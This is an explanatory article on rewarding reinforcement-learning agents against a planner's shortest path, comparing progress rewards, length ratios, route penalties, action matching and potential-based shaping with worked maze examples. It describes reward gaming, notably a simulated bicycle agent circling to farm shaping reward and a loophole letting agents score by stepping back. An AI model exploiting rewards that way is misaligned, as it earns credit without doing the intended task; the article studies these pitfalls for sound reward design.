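# Rewarding an AI Agent for Matching a Planner's Shortest Path: What the Method Gains and What It Hides

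## What is an oracle's shortest path, and why reward an agent against it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical scores for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise its total score. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play board games, steer robots and fly drones, and they now apply it to language models too. A persistent difficulty is that informative scores can be rare. For example, a robot rewarded only for finding a door gets no hint of the right direction until it has found the door at least once.

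In many training problems, though, the designer can easily compute the answer. A simulated building comes with a floor plan, and an ordinary search program can use it to find the shortest route almost instantly. Such a program is an *oracle*, meaning that it computes the best solution to a training problem, often from information the agent lacks. The designer can then score the agent at every step by how well its movements agree with the oracle's solution.

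### A maze with nine rooms

```
W — A — B — C
|           |
X — Z       D
|           |
Y           G
```

A robot starts in room A and has to reach the exit, G. The lines are doors. The robot's current room is the *state*, and a move through a door is an *action*. The *policy* is the rule the robot uses to pick an action from what it observes. In a maze this small, the policy can be a table with one entry per room, but a robot with a camera needs a neural network. After each action, the environment returns a *reward*, which is a single number. Suppose the reward is 1 for entering G and 0 for every other move. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start to the exit.

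The *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. Here, each step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* of 0.9. The robot can get from A to G in four moves, so the reward comes three steps after the first move and the return is 0.9³, or 0.729. If the robot first looks into W and comes back, it needs six moves and the return drops to 0.59. Shorter routes therefore earn a higher return, even though the reward itself doesn't depend on length.

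A *value function* gives the average return from each state under a given policy. Under the best policy, D has the value 1, C has 0.9, B has 0.81, A has 0.729 and W has 0.656. The values rise towards the exit, so a robot that had them could step to the neighbouring room with the highest one. An untrained robot has to estimate them from experience.

### Why a reward at the exit alone teaches slowly

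At first the robot picks doors at random. It has a 1 in 16 chance of walking straight to G, and on average it needs 48 moves, twelve times the minimum, because it keeps going back into the western rooms. Every reward is 0 until it arrives, so it has no reason to prefer one door over another. It learns little even from its first arrival, because the simplest value-learning methods pass credit back one room at a time. That arrival raises the estimate for D, but the estimate for C doesn't rise until a later episode.

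Researchers call such a reward *sparse*. A *dense* reward gives informative feedback at most steps. A computer can simulate 48 moves almost instantly, so the concern is how search time grows with the problem. In a plain corridor where the robot can turn back, the average search time grows with the square of the length, which is tolerable. The search takes far longer when mistakes end the episode. *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017) describes a chain of N states in which one of two actions leads onward, the other ends the attempt, and only the last state gives a reward. A random policy reaches the end with probability 2^−(N−1), which is one episode in 1,024 with 11 states and about one in a million with 21.

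*Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that when the path to the reward is long and specific, an agent that mostly repeats its current best action and occasionally tries a random one is unlikely to find that path in reasonable time. It may instead settle into familiar behaviour that earns nothing.

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) finds that rare rewards slow learning much more than late ones in a model simple enough to solve on paper. The agent observes some features of a moving target, commits to a sequence of velocities, and collects most of its reward according to how near it ends up to the target. A small target can make the task hard because few sequences hit it, and a long sequence can make it hard because the agent cannot tell which step deserves the credit. Learning time grows exponentially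 with the size of the initial miss and with the number of spatial dimensions. By the paper's formula, a start four target-widths away takes roughly fifteen times as long to correct as a start three widths away. The number of time steps had no comparable effect. The agent first learned to hit the target and then straightened its path, and this second phase was short.

In some respects, the model makes learning from late rewards easier than it is in practice. It follows the average update, which leaves out the noise that makes credit hard to assign. Vastola and Rajan also set the starting conditions so that extra steps do not push the agent's endpoint further from the target, whereas in a maze a longer route is usually harder to hit by chance. In one case they found that the slowdown shrinks from exponential to polynomial. This happens when the features the agent observes vary widely between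 episodes, because learning then temporarily widens the range of behaviour the agent tries. Still, the result suggests that a helpful extra signal has to give the agent information while it is still far from succeeding. Giving the same rare reward a little earlier would not do that.

The share of moves that earn a reward is a poor guide to difficulty. *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) gives an example with 101 possible transitions, 3 of which lead to the goal. Closing up to four unrewarded passages raised the share of rewarded moves from 3 in 101 to as much as 3 in 97, but random explorers then reached the goal less often, presumably because they had been using those passages to get there.

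The usual remedy is to add a dense reward, such as one for getting closer to the goal. In a maze, this requires the designer to be able to compute the shortest path between the agent and the goal, as *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey of exploration methods, notes. Straight-line distance is misleading wherever there are walls. Counting one move per row or column, Room Z is three moves from G if the walls are ignored, but seven by the shortest open route.

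### How the oracle finds the path

*Breadth-first search* explores the maze in rings. It starts in room A, then lists every room one door away (B and W), every new room one door further (C and X), then D, Y and Z, and finally G. For each new room, the program records the room that led to it. When it reaches G, it follows these records back to A, which gives the route A, B, C, D, G. No shorter route exists, because the search would have reached G in an earlier ring.

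The same search can start from the goal. Because these doors open both ways, it gives every room's *distance-to-go*, d(s), the length of the shortest path from state s to the goal. This distance is 1 for D, 2 for C, 3 for B, 4 for A, and 7 for the dead ends Y and Z. These distances are often more useful to a reward designer than a single route because they cover the rooms the robot may stray into.

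Breadth-first search looked at all nine rooms to find a path through five. *A\** (pronounced "A-star") saves effort by estimating the remaining cost. For each room n, it adds the cost of getting there, g(n), to an estimate of the cost from there to the goal, h(n), and it always continues from the room with the lowest sum, f(n) = g(n) + h(n). Suppose the estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between the room and G, ignoring walls. From A the program can reach B, with f = 1 + 3 = 4, or W, with f = 1 + 5 = 6. It continues from B, then C, then D, each with a sum of 4, and reaches G without searching the western wing. The route is guaranteed to be the shortest if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. If some doors take longer to pass than others, *A\** still works with g as the total time, whereas breadth-first search would count doors and might pick a slower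 route.

Both methods make strong assumptions. *A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A\** (Chrestien, Komenda and colleagues, 2022) defines planning as taking place in a model of the environment that the user provides: a graph of all possible states, the transitions between them, a cost for each transition, an initial state and a set of goal states. The oracle needs the whole graph, the right costs and a known goal. It also has to break ties, and some problems have exponentially many solutions of equal cost.

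*Search on the Replay Buffer* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2019) uses a reward of −1 for every step, without discounting, and ends the episode at the goal. The value of a state under the best policy is then exactly −d(s), where d(s) is the number of steps on the shortest path from s to the goal. Breadth-first search therefore computes in one pass the value that a learner with this reward has to estimate from many episodes.

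### Why train a policy when the planner already works

A designer should let the planner drive the robot if the map is available at the time of use and the planner can find the shortest route fast enough. The reason to train a policy instead is that one of these two conditions often fails outside the simulator.

A missing map is the more common obstacle. Wei, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *NavOL*, train an indoor robot with a planner that works on a mesh of all the walkable surfaces in a simulated home. The planner finds the shortest path, shifts its corners away from obstacles and smooths the result. When the robot enters a new home, it has no such mesh, only colour and depth images and a goal. Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *SPOC*, give their robot only colour cameras, with no depth sensor or satellite positioning. Search over raw images is hard to set up because a planner must generate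 valid states and measure the distance between them. Eysenbach and colleagues observe that, for a robot arm stacking blocks, generating a state would mean producing a photorealistic picture. Similarly, a language model solving a maze from a written description has a text prompt instead of a map.

A robot could also build its own map as it goes and plan on that, as many navigation systems do. This takes time, and a fast drone has little because its sensors have limited range. *Learning Perception-Aware Agile Flight in Cluttered Environments* (2022) therefore compares a learned policy with a mapping-based method on the delay between depth image and control command, as well as on flight time and success. In *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021), the planner runs only during training, where a simulation can supply a complete three-dimensional model of the surroundings, perfect knowledge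 of the drone's state and unlimited computing time. The policy learns from this planner, using a network light enough to run on board at the rate that high-speed flight requires.

### Copying the oracle and being scored against it

An oracle can train a policy in two ways. The more direct is *imitation learning*, which treats the oracle's choices as correct answers. *Invariance is Key to Generalization* (2023) describes a simple version. A planner finds shortest paths between random points in 72 simulated indoor maps. Each training example pairs a camera image and the robot's current and goal positions with the planner's action (turn left, turn right or go forward). Training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the planner's action. The loss is zero when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the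 probability falls to zero. The robot doesn't need to act during this training.

For the same reason, a small error during use can take the robot to places the examples never covered, where it errs again. Wei and colleagues counter this by letting the robot act in the simulator while the planner supplies the right continuation from wherever the robot ends up. The robot follows its own plan with probability 0.8 and the planner's otherwise. This is still imitation, with no reward.

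In reinforcement learning with an oracle, the robot acts, and a formula uses the oracle's solution to compute a reward for that action. In room A, an imitation learner receives the answer "east". A reinforcement learner that goes west receives only a low reward and has to try other doors to find out which one scores better, so it gets less information per step. But it maximises the total reward over the whole episode, and the designer can add other terms to that total, most importantly a reward for reaching the goal. The agent can then depart from the oracle's choice when doing so increases the total.

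Imitating shortest paths can work well. Ehsani and colleagues trained their robot to copy shortest-path planners in about 200,000 generated houses. It succeeded in 49.9% of attempts, averaged over four household tasks in unseen simulated homes, close to 30 percentage points above agents they had carefully tuned with reinforcement learning. Scale seems to have mattered a great deal, since an earlier attempt to imitate shortest paths, which they cite, reached 4.4% on a search task. A designer who has an oracle can therefore train an agent to imitate it, and needs a reason to build a reward from it instead.

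*Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a drone for being near a planner's trajectory only while it learns the basics among widely spaced pillars, then fine-tunes it in harder surroundings. The paper states that the drone is not meant to reproduce the trajectories exactly. It reports that in cluttered space, where many routes are nearly as good as the best, rewarding closeness to one of them impedes learning.

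The nine-room maze has the same problem if we add a room Q in the gap south of B and west of D, with a door to each. The route A, B, Q, D, G then takes four moves, the same as the route through C. The oracle returns only one of the two, and which one may depend on the order in which the program happens to list the doors. The returned route is the *reference path*, the solution against which the designer compares the agent. Suppose it runs through C. A robot in Q is two moves from the exit, just like a robot in C, so a reward computed from distance-to-go is the same for both. A reward computed from closeness to the reference path is lower for the robot in Q because it is off that path, although it will get out just as soon.

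Standard advice in reinforcement learning is that a reward should specify what the designer wants done and leave the agent to find out how. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, for example, may capture them and still lose the game. Rewards built from an oracle specify some of the "how", which gives the agent guidance long before it can succeed on its own. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that such extra rewards can bias an agent towards inferior solutions and discourage it from seeking new ones. The central question is therefore whether the agent learns to reach the goal or learns to resemble the planner. While the way through C is open, both kinds of agent take the same four moves and earn the same score. If the door between C and D is locked, only an agent that learned to reach the goal has learned anything that would send it through Q.

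## Which forms does such a reward take?

Most rewards built from an oracle take one of four forms. A *progress reward* depends on the agent's distance from the goal, and a *length ratio* depends on the length of its route. A *route penalty* and *action matching* both depend on how closely the agent follows one route that the oracle returned. A small grid without walls is enough to show the difference.

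```
A  A  A  G
A  .  .  R
A  .  .  R
S  R  R  R
```

The agent starts in cell S, at (0,0), and has to reach G, at (3,3). It can move one cell up, down, left or right. The shortest path length, L\*, is 6, because every route needs at least three moves to the right and three moves up. Those six moves work in any order, so 20 different routes tie for the shortest. The number of ties grows quickly with grid size, reaching 48,620 between opposite corners of an open 10×10 grid.

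Suppose the oracle returns a route that goes right three times and then up three times, through the cells marked R, while the agent goes up three times and then right three times, through the cells marked A. No route is shorter than the agent's, so a reward for solving the problem should give the agent the maximum score.

### Progress reward

A progress reward is the fall in distance-to-go over one step. If a move takes the agent from state s to state s′, the reward is

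d(s) − d(s′)

Each of the agent's six moves brings it one cell closer to G and earns a reward of 1. The total is 6, the same as for the oracle's route.

A standard instance comes from Habitat, a simulator in which virtual robots move through scanned buildings. Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, trained robots to reach a point whose coordinates they know, in buildings for which they have no map. The reward for each action is

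d(s) − d(s′) − 0.01, plus 10 on reaching the goal

Here d(s) is the distance-to-go in metres, which navigation researchers call the *geodesic distance*. The robot can move forward 0.25 metres or turn 10 degrees, so a forward move straight along the shortest path gets a reward of 0.24 and a turn on the spot gets −0.01.

The small step penalty is needed because progress alone does not favour short routes. Suppose the agent on the grid goes right twice, steps back to the left, goes right twice more and then up three times. It arrives after 8 moves. Seven of them earn 1 each and the step back loses 1, so the total is again 6. Every route that arrives gets this total, because each distance along the way appears in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves only the distance at the start minus the distance at the end.

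With Habitat's penalty of 0.01 per step, the 6-step route scores 5.94 and the 8-step route 5.92. With a discount factor of 0.9 and no step penalty, they score 4.69 and 4.08. In a building, the step penalty is a weak incentive. Two metres of unnecessary walking take eight extra forward moves and reduce the score by 0.08, while a successful 10-metre trip earns nearly 20.

*Learning to Set Waypoints for Audio-Visual Navigation* (2020) describes a variant with a fixed reward of 0.25 for reducing the geodesic distance and an equal penalty for increasing it. This is the same reward on another scale if all moves have the same length. Otherwise, the rewards and penalties no longer cancel when the robot returns to where it began. For example, two short moves towards the goal and one long move back to the start would earn 0.25, less the penalty for each step.

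### Length ratio

The length ratio compares the agent's whole route with the shortest possible one:

L\*/L

L is the length of the agent's route to the goal. All 20 shortest routes on the grid score 1, and the 8-step route scores 6/8, or 0.75. The oracle has to supply only one number per problem, and it doesn't matter which of the tied routes it found.

The length ratio makes sense only for an agent that reaches the goal, and it comes at the end of the episode, so by itself it is as sparse as a reward at the exit. *DD-PPO* (Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues, 2019) combined it with the progress reward. At each step, the robots received the decrease in geodesic distance to the goal, minus 0.01, with a discount factor of 0.99. The final reward was 2.5 times the SPL instead of a fixed bonus. The SPL equals the length ratio if the robot succeeds and zero if it fails.

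After 2.5 billion steps of training, the best of these robots failed in about one in a thousand test episodes. Their routes came within 3% of the shortest-path oracle's, in buildings they had never seen and without a map. They had a depth camera and perfect knowledge of their position, and few designers can run that much training. Still, robots can learn to take nearly the shortest route without a reward for following any particular one.

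The weight on path length varies a lot between designs. *Seek Before You Move* (2026), which trains an agent to follow written directions through a building, gives 1 + 0.2 × SPL for success and −0.5 for failure. Under this reward, the 6-step route on the grid would earn 1.2 and the 8-step route 1.15. The shorter route is worth taking only if it raises the risk of failing by less than three percentage points.

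*A Fully Controllable Agent in the Path Planning using Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, 2022) uses the difference L\* − L instead of the ratio. The difference is 0 for any shortest route and −2 for the 8-step one. Two wasted steps lower this reward by the same amount on a long trip as on a short one. They lower the ratio less as the trip gets longer, so a 62-step route still scores 0.97 when the shortest route is 60 steps.

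### A maze reward that combines progress and length

Language models often produce a whole route as text before anything is scored, so the reward has to judge the finished answer. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, do this for 17×17 mazes. Their policy is a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, which reads the maze as a string of symbols and writes a sequence of moves. A program replays the moves and computes

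½ · min(1, (L\* − d)/L\*) + ½ · min(1, L\*/L)

The first half of the reward is for progress and depends on d, the breadth-first distance from the final cell to the goal. If the route ends further from the goal than it started, this half is zero. The second half is the length ratio, which the policy receives only if the route reaches the goal. A malformed answer or a move into a wall makes the whole reward zero.

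On the 4×4 grid, any shortest route scores 1 and the 8-step route scores 0.5 + 0.375 = 0.875. An agent that goes up three times and stops is three moves from the goal, so it scores 0.25. Stopping one move short scores 0.42, the highest score for a failed attempt on this grid. In a maze of any size, an agent scores more than one half if it reaches the goal and less than one half if it doesn't, so it can't do better by stopping nearby.

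Ramasubramanian and colleagues remove between 5% and 30% of the interior walls from each maze, which creates alternative routes. Their reward suits these mazes because it gives full credit for any shortest route.

But partial credit alone did not make the mazes learnable. In one experiment, the initial policy found a shortest path in only 0.024% of its attempts. GRPO and RLOO, two common training methods that maximise the average reward, barely improved the policy, even with 256 attempts per maze at each training step. The paper's own method, which puts more weight on rare high scores, learned from the same reward with 16 attempts per maze.

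### Route penalty

A route penalty grows with the agent's distance from the reference path. If x is the agent's position after a move and P is the set of points on the path, a common version is

−min ‖x − p‖, over all points p in P

*MAPPER* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this version with a path from *A\**. On the grid, the agent's first move takes it to (0,1), one cell from the nearest R cell or the start. Its next four positions are 2, 3, 2 and 1 cells away, and its last move puts it on G, where the path ends. The penalties add up to −9, even though no route is shorter than the agent's.

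The 8-step route has a penalty of 0 because it never leaves the reference path; even its step back lands on a cell on that path. The route penalty therefore ranks a wasteful route above a perfect one, and adding other terms doesn't necessarily fix this. If we add the route penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to progress with a step cost of 0.01, the agent's 6-step route scores 5.94 − 9λ and the 8-step route scores 5.92. The wasteful route therefore scores higher when λ exceeds about 0.002.

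Some designers compare positions step by step instead of looking for the nearest point. Pula, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, add up the squared distances between the agent's position and the optimal trajectory's position at each step. The agent's penalty on the grid is then 38, since after three moves it is in the opposite corner from the oracle. The 8-step route now has a penalty too, 14 over its first six moves, because the agent is late at every point after the step back. Comparing by time discourages delay, but it requires the agent to match the oracle's schedule as well as its route.

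A route penalty is easier to defend when leaving the route is itself undesirable. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) rewards a simulated car for progress along a series of waypoints and subtracts terms for its sideways distance from the planned route and for pointing the wrong way. Other cars and the edge of the road limit where the car can safely drive, so it has fewer good alternatives to the planned route than an agent on an open grid.

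### Action matching

Action matching scores the agent's choices instead of its positions. If a is the agent's action and a\* the oracle's, the reward is

1 if a = a\*, otherwise 0

The result depends on how the designer obtains a\*. The designer can compute the oracle's sequence once and keep it fixed. On the grid, that sequence is right, right, right, up, up, up, and the agent's is the reverse, so the agent scores 0 of 6. An agent that picks one of the 20 shortest routes at random would average 3 of 6 and get a perfect score one time in twenty.

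Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLN-R1*, use a fixed sequence to train a model that reads directions such as "turn left into the hallway" and watches video from a robot's camera. The model predicts the next six actions, each of which is forward, left, right or stop. The reward is the sum of

γᵏ · (1 if the predicted action equals the recorded one, otherwise 0)

over the six predictions, with k running from 0 to 5 and γ below 1, so that earlier actions count more. If γ were 0.9, a correct first action would add 1 and a correct sixth action 0.59.

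The recorded actions come from routes that a planner computed in advance. *Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) describes making such routes with a search based on *A\**, which found an approximately shortest path from each waypoint to the next through a building. These routes average about 56 actions, with moves of 0.25 metres and turns of 15 degrees. With steps this small, a robot that turns one step later than the planner did will often end up in almost the same place. But comparing its actions with a fixed sequence counts both the late turn and the forward move before it as errors.

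The other option is to let the oracle plan again from wherever the agent is. Suppose the oracle goes right whenever right lies on a shortest route. The agent's three moves up still count as errors, although each is part of a shortest route. Once the agent reaches the top row, both go right, so the last three moves match and the score is 3 of 6. Planning again removes the penalty for straying earlier, but the score still depends on how the oracle breaks ties.

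*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) tested how much this flexibility helps, using action matching as a training loss. The target was always the next action on the shortest path from the agent's current position. In one condition, the agent was moved along the shortest path during training, so it saw only states on that path. In the other, it followed its own choices, so it also received targets for states off that path. Success in familiar buildings was 27.1% in the first condition and 38.6% in the second, but in unfamiliar buildings it rose only from 19.6% to 21.8%.

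The replanning version has a loophole when it is used as a reward. Seven of the moves in the 8-step route match the oracle, so the route earns 7 points, one more than the oracle's route. Each step back gives the agent another chance to match the oracle. The designer can close the loophole by giving 1 point for every move that brings the agent closer to the goal and subtracting 1 for every move that takes it further away, which on this grid is the same as the progress reward.

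### Distance to the goal and distance to one solution

The table collects the scores, without discounts or step costs.

| | Oracle's route, 6 steps | Agent's route, 6 steps | Route with a step back, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reward | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Length ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Maze reward of Ramasubramanian and colleagues | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Route penalty, nearest cell | 0 | −9 | 0 |
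| Action matching, fixed sequence | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Action matching, oracle replans | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 7 of 8 |

The forms differ in whether the score depends on which of the 20 shortest routes the oracle takes. If the oracle had gone up first, the agent's route penalty would be 0 and it would match 6 of 6 actions without changing its behaviour, because a route penalty and ordinary action matching measure how far the agent is from one chosen solution. The progress reward, the length ratio and the maze reward would stay the same, because they measure how far the agent is from the goal or how much longer its route was than necessary.

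Recent work on following directions has moved towards rewarding the agent for reaching the goal. *SimpleVLN* (2026) starts by imitating expert actions and finishes with reinforcement learning on a reward of 1 or 0 for completing the task, because completion is what counts in the end. In *ActiveVLN*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a model by imitation until it succeeded in 38.5% of episodes in unfamiliar buildings, then compared two ways of training it further. Training on an expert's corrections, which is action matching with a replanning oracle, raised the success rate to 45.4%. Reinforcement learning with a reward only for stopping within three metres of the target raised it to 50.1%, in less training time. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. The reinforcement learning still used the oracle in a minor way, since the program stopped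 any attempt that grew to more than twice the length of the expert's route.

An agent can see the reference path without being rewarded for following it. In *Path-conditioned Reinforcement Learning-based Local Planning for Long-Range Navigation* (2026), a robot receives a planned path as part of its input, but its reward has no term for staying close to that path. The robot also earns a bonus for shortcuts, which are moves that skip a large part of the path. It can therefore use the plan as guidance and depart from it when it finds a better route.

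Sometimes, though, the route is part of the task. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) trains agents on two sets of directions with the same action-matching loss but different oracles. For one set, the oracle picks the reachable point nearest to the target. The other set describes walks through specific rooms in order, often not by the shortest path. For these, the oracle picks a point on the described route about three metres from the agent, to steer the agent back towards the route. Someone who asks a robot to go through the kitchen has made the kitchen part of the goal, but the grid problem doesn't require the agent to pass through the bottom right corner.

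## Why does the signal speed up learning, and when does it stop helping?

A progress reward gives an agent feedback at every step, but any extra reward can also change which behaviour earns the most reward overall. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards a goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and was not penalised on the other half.

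A progress reward avoids this because the agent loses the reward it gained for approaching the goal when it moves away again. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that a family of extra rewards is safe for the same reason.

### Extra rewards that cannot change the best policy

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*. Each move from s to s′ then earns, on top of the ordinary reward, the amount

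γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. This is *potential-based shaping*. If Φ(s) = −d(s) and there is no discounting (γ = 1), the extra amount is d(s) − d(s′), which is the progress reward. The theorem holds for any potential: a policy is the best one with the extra reward if and only if it is the best one without it.

The proof is short, and Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives it for episodes that end. Take an episode of three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. Discounting multiplies the second extra reward by γ and the third by γ², so the extra rewards add up to

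[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

As with the progress reward, everything between the start and the end cancels. For an episode of N moves, this leaves

shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because it doesn't choose where it starts. If the potential is also 0 wherever an episode ends, shaping changes every return from a given start by the same amount. This preserves the whole ranking of policies, so a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

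Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that no other added reward has this guarantee in every environment. A route penalty, for example, lacks the guarantee because the agent loses reward for every step off the path and never gets it back.

### The potential where an episode ends

The requirement that final states have a potential of 0 is easy to overlook. Grześ gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. The designer has given the worse state a potential of 1,000 and the better one a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a potential of 0 where the agent stands, entering the worse state earns 900 and entering the better one earns 109, so the agent learns to choose the worse state. Setting both final potentials to 0 corrects this.

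The potential −d(s) is already 0 at the goal, but the state in which time runs out is also a final state, and its potential may not be 0. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from its goal and is 1 metre short when the episode ends. Without discounting, it keeps a progress reward of 9. To meet the condition, the designer has to treat the potential of that last state as 0, which raises the robot's total progress reward to 10. The robot would also have received 10 by reaching the goal or by standing still the whole time, so only the original reward distinguishes the three outcomes.

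Designers often want to give partial credit instead. The maze reward of Ramasubramanian and colleagues does this, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Under that reward, an agent that is certain of its route still has no reason to stop early, but an uncertain agent might. If an agent on the 4×4 grid is one move from the goal and only 40% sure that the last move is open, trying the move is worth 0.40 on average, because hitting a wall scores 0, while stopping is worth 0.42. Partial credit makes failed attempts informative, but it sometimes rewards the agent for stopping just short of the goal.

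### What the agent gains from exact distances

Now let every move cost 1, with no discounting. The value of a state under the best policy is then −d(s), as in the work of Eysenbach and colleagues. If the designer uses this value as the potential, the total reward for a move is

−1 + d(s) − d(s′)

In the nine-room maze, room A is four moves from the exit. The robot's options there are as follows.

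| Move from room A | Distance afterwards | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| East to B | 3 | 0 |
| Into a wall | 4 | −1 |
| West to W | 5 | −2 |

Going west costs 2 because the robot wastes one move and needs another to come back.

These numbers are the *advantages* of the three moves under the optimal policy. An action's advantage is the return from taking it and then following the policy, minus the return from following the policy from the start. An action that leads from s to s′ gives a reward of −1, and the best possible return from s′ is −d(s′), so the total return is −1 − d(s′). Following the optimal policy from s gives a return of −d(s). The difference, −1 − d(s′) + d(s), is the shaped reward. It is never positive because no action has a higher return than the optimal one.

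The agent therefore no longer has to think ahead. According to *Truncated Horizon Policy Search* (Sun, Bagnell and Boots, 2018), the exact value shortens the planning horizon to one step, so the move with the highest immediate reward is the optimal move, provided the agent can tell its state from what it observes.

Suppose the robot is a simple value learner that starts with an estimate of 0 for every move in every room and always chooses a move with the highest estimate. An optimal move earns 0 and leads to a room where the best estimate is also 0, so its estimate stays at 0. A wrong move earns −1 or −2, so its estimate drops below 0 after one try and the robot never repeats it in that room. With a reward only at the exit, the robot would have to find the exit by chance before it learned anything.

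Over a whole episode, the shaped rewards add up to L\* − L, which is the negative of the number of wasted moves. Lee used this difference as the reward for the finished route. The 8-step route on the 4×4 grid scores −2 either way, but with shaping the agent receives the −2 when it steps back and 0 for every other move.

Potential-based shaping speeds up learning only by changing when rewards arrive, so an algorithm has to be able to use that timing. Shaping adds the same constant to the total return of every attempt from a given start, so a training method that compares only those totals gains nothing from it. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) objects to using shaping on its own because an ordinary algorithm keeps exploring to work out the long-term consequences of its actions, even though the immediate reward is now enough to choose between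 them.

Shaping can also help on long routes, where neighbouring states far from the goal have nearly equal values. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, a state 500 steps away has a value of about 0.0066. The next state towards the goal is worth only 0.00007 more, so a tiny error in the estimates can reverse their order. Venugopal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy Reward Shaping*, simulated such errors along five expert routes through a very large maze. Even slight noise made the estimated value fall at many points where it should have risen, especially far from the goal. They then added a reward based on how close to the goal the agent tends to end up from each state. They learned this reward from recorded data instead of computing it with a planner. Averaged over 13 simulated movement and object-handling tasks, performance was 2.2 times that of the same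 algorithm with the sparse reward.

### What changes with discounting

Most agents discount later rewards, and −d(s) is then no longer the value of a state. Gehring, Asai and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Classical Planning*, derive the correction. If every step costs 1, a state d steps from the goal has the value

−(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵈ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor of 0.99, a state 100 steps from the goal is worth about −63.

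The theorem still covers the potential −d(s), so the best policy doesn't change, but the immediate rewards are much less helpful. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent 20 steps from the goal receives 1.9 for an optimal move, 1 for bumping into a wall and 0.1 for stepping away. If it tries the wall first, it gets a positive reward and has to try the other moves to discover that the optimal move earns more. With the discounted distance as the potential, the same moves earn 0, −0.12 and −0.23. The discounted distance also stays finite in dead ends where the goal is out of reach and d(s) is infinite.

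Many navigation rewards leave out the discount factor and use the plain difference d(s) − d(s′), even though the agent discounts future rewards. The theorem covers d(s) − γd(s′). The plain difference is smaller by (1 − γ)d(s′), which in effect penalises the agent at every step for being far from the goal. In the design of Wijmans and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.99, this extra penalty is 0.1 per step at a distance of 10 metres. That is ten times the explicit step penalty, so those robots had a stronger reason to hurry than the explicit penalty suggests. The extra penalty is probably harmless where all short routes are equally safe, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

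Gehring and colleagues tested their corrected potential on eight standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks, loading ferries and delivering parcels. They used two general-purpose planning heuristics, which estimate the distance to the goal by solving a simplified version of the problem rather than computing it exactly. They trained each agent for 50,000 steps and repeated every experiment 20 times. In parcel delivery, agents without shaping reached the goal an average of 93 times during training, and agents with shaping reached it about 500 times. In ferry loading, the average rose from 516 to at least 949. One of the heuristics produced no improvement on a task of visiting every cell in a grid.

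Even when the agent reached more goals in training, the values it learned did not always guide search better than the heuristic itself. Gehring and colleagues used the learned values to guide a search program on new problems. In block stacking, the program solved 126 of 250 problems with the better heuristic alone, 73 with values learned without shaping and 187 with values learned with shaping. In parcel delivery, it solved 243 of 250 with the better heuristic alone, but only 80 with values learned using that heuristic for shaping. A designer who already has a good heuristic should therefore check that training has improved on it.

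### When the distances are wrong

Heuristics can mislead an agent that looks only one step ahead. In the nine-room maze, counting rows and columns makes the dead end Z look 3 moves from the exit instead of 7, and the room next to it, X, look 4 moves away. An agent in Z receives −1 for bumping into a wall and −2 for going back to X, so if it considers only the next reward, it bumps into the wall forever. Leaving gives a higher total reward only if the agent looks at least five moves ahead, far enough to reach C, where the estimate is 2.

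Sun and colleagues turned this into a training method. They shape the reward with an estimated value and let the agent maximise the total over the next k steps. A perfect estimate allows k = 1, which resembles imitation learning, and a useless one requires the whole episode, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most ε. Looking one step ahead can cost the agent an amount in the order of

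γε/(1 − γ)

while looking k steps ahead reduces the bound to the order of

γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ)

With a discount factor of 0.9, these are 9ε for one step and about 0.5ε for ten. The bad case for one step can arise with two parallel rows of states, where the agent can switch rows at every step. One row has no penalty and the other has a penalty of 1 per step. If the estimate makes the penalized row look slightly better, the agent chooses it every time and keeps receiving the penalty.

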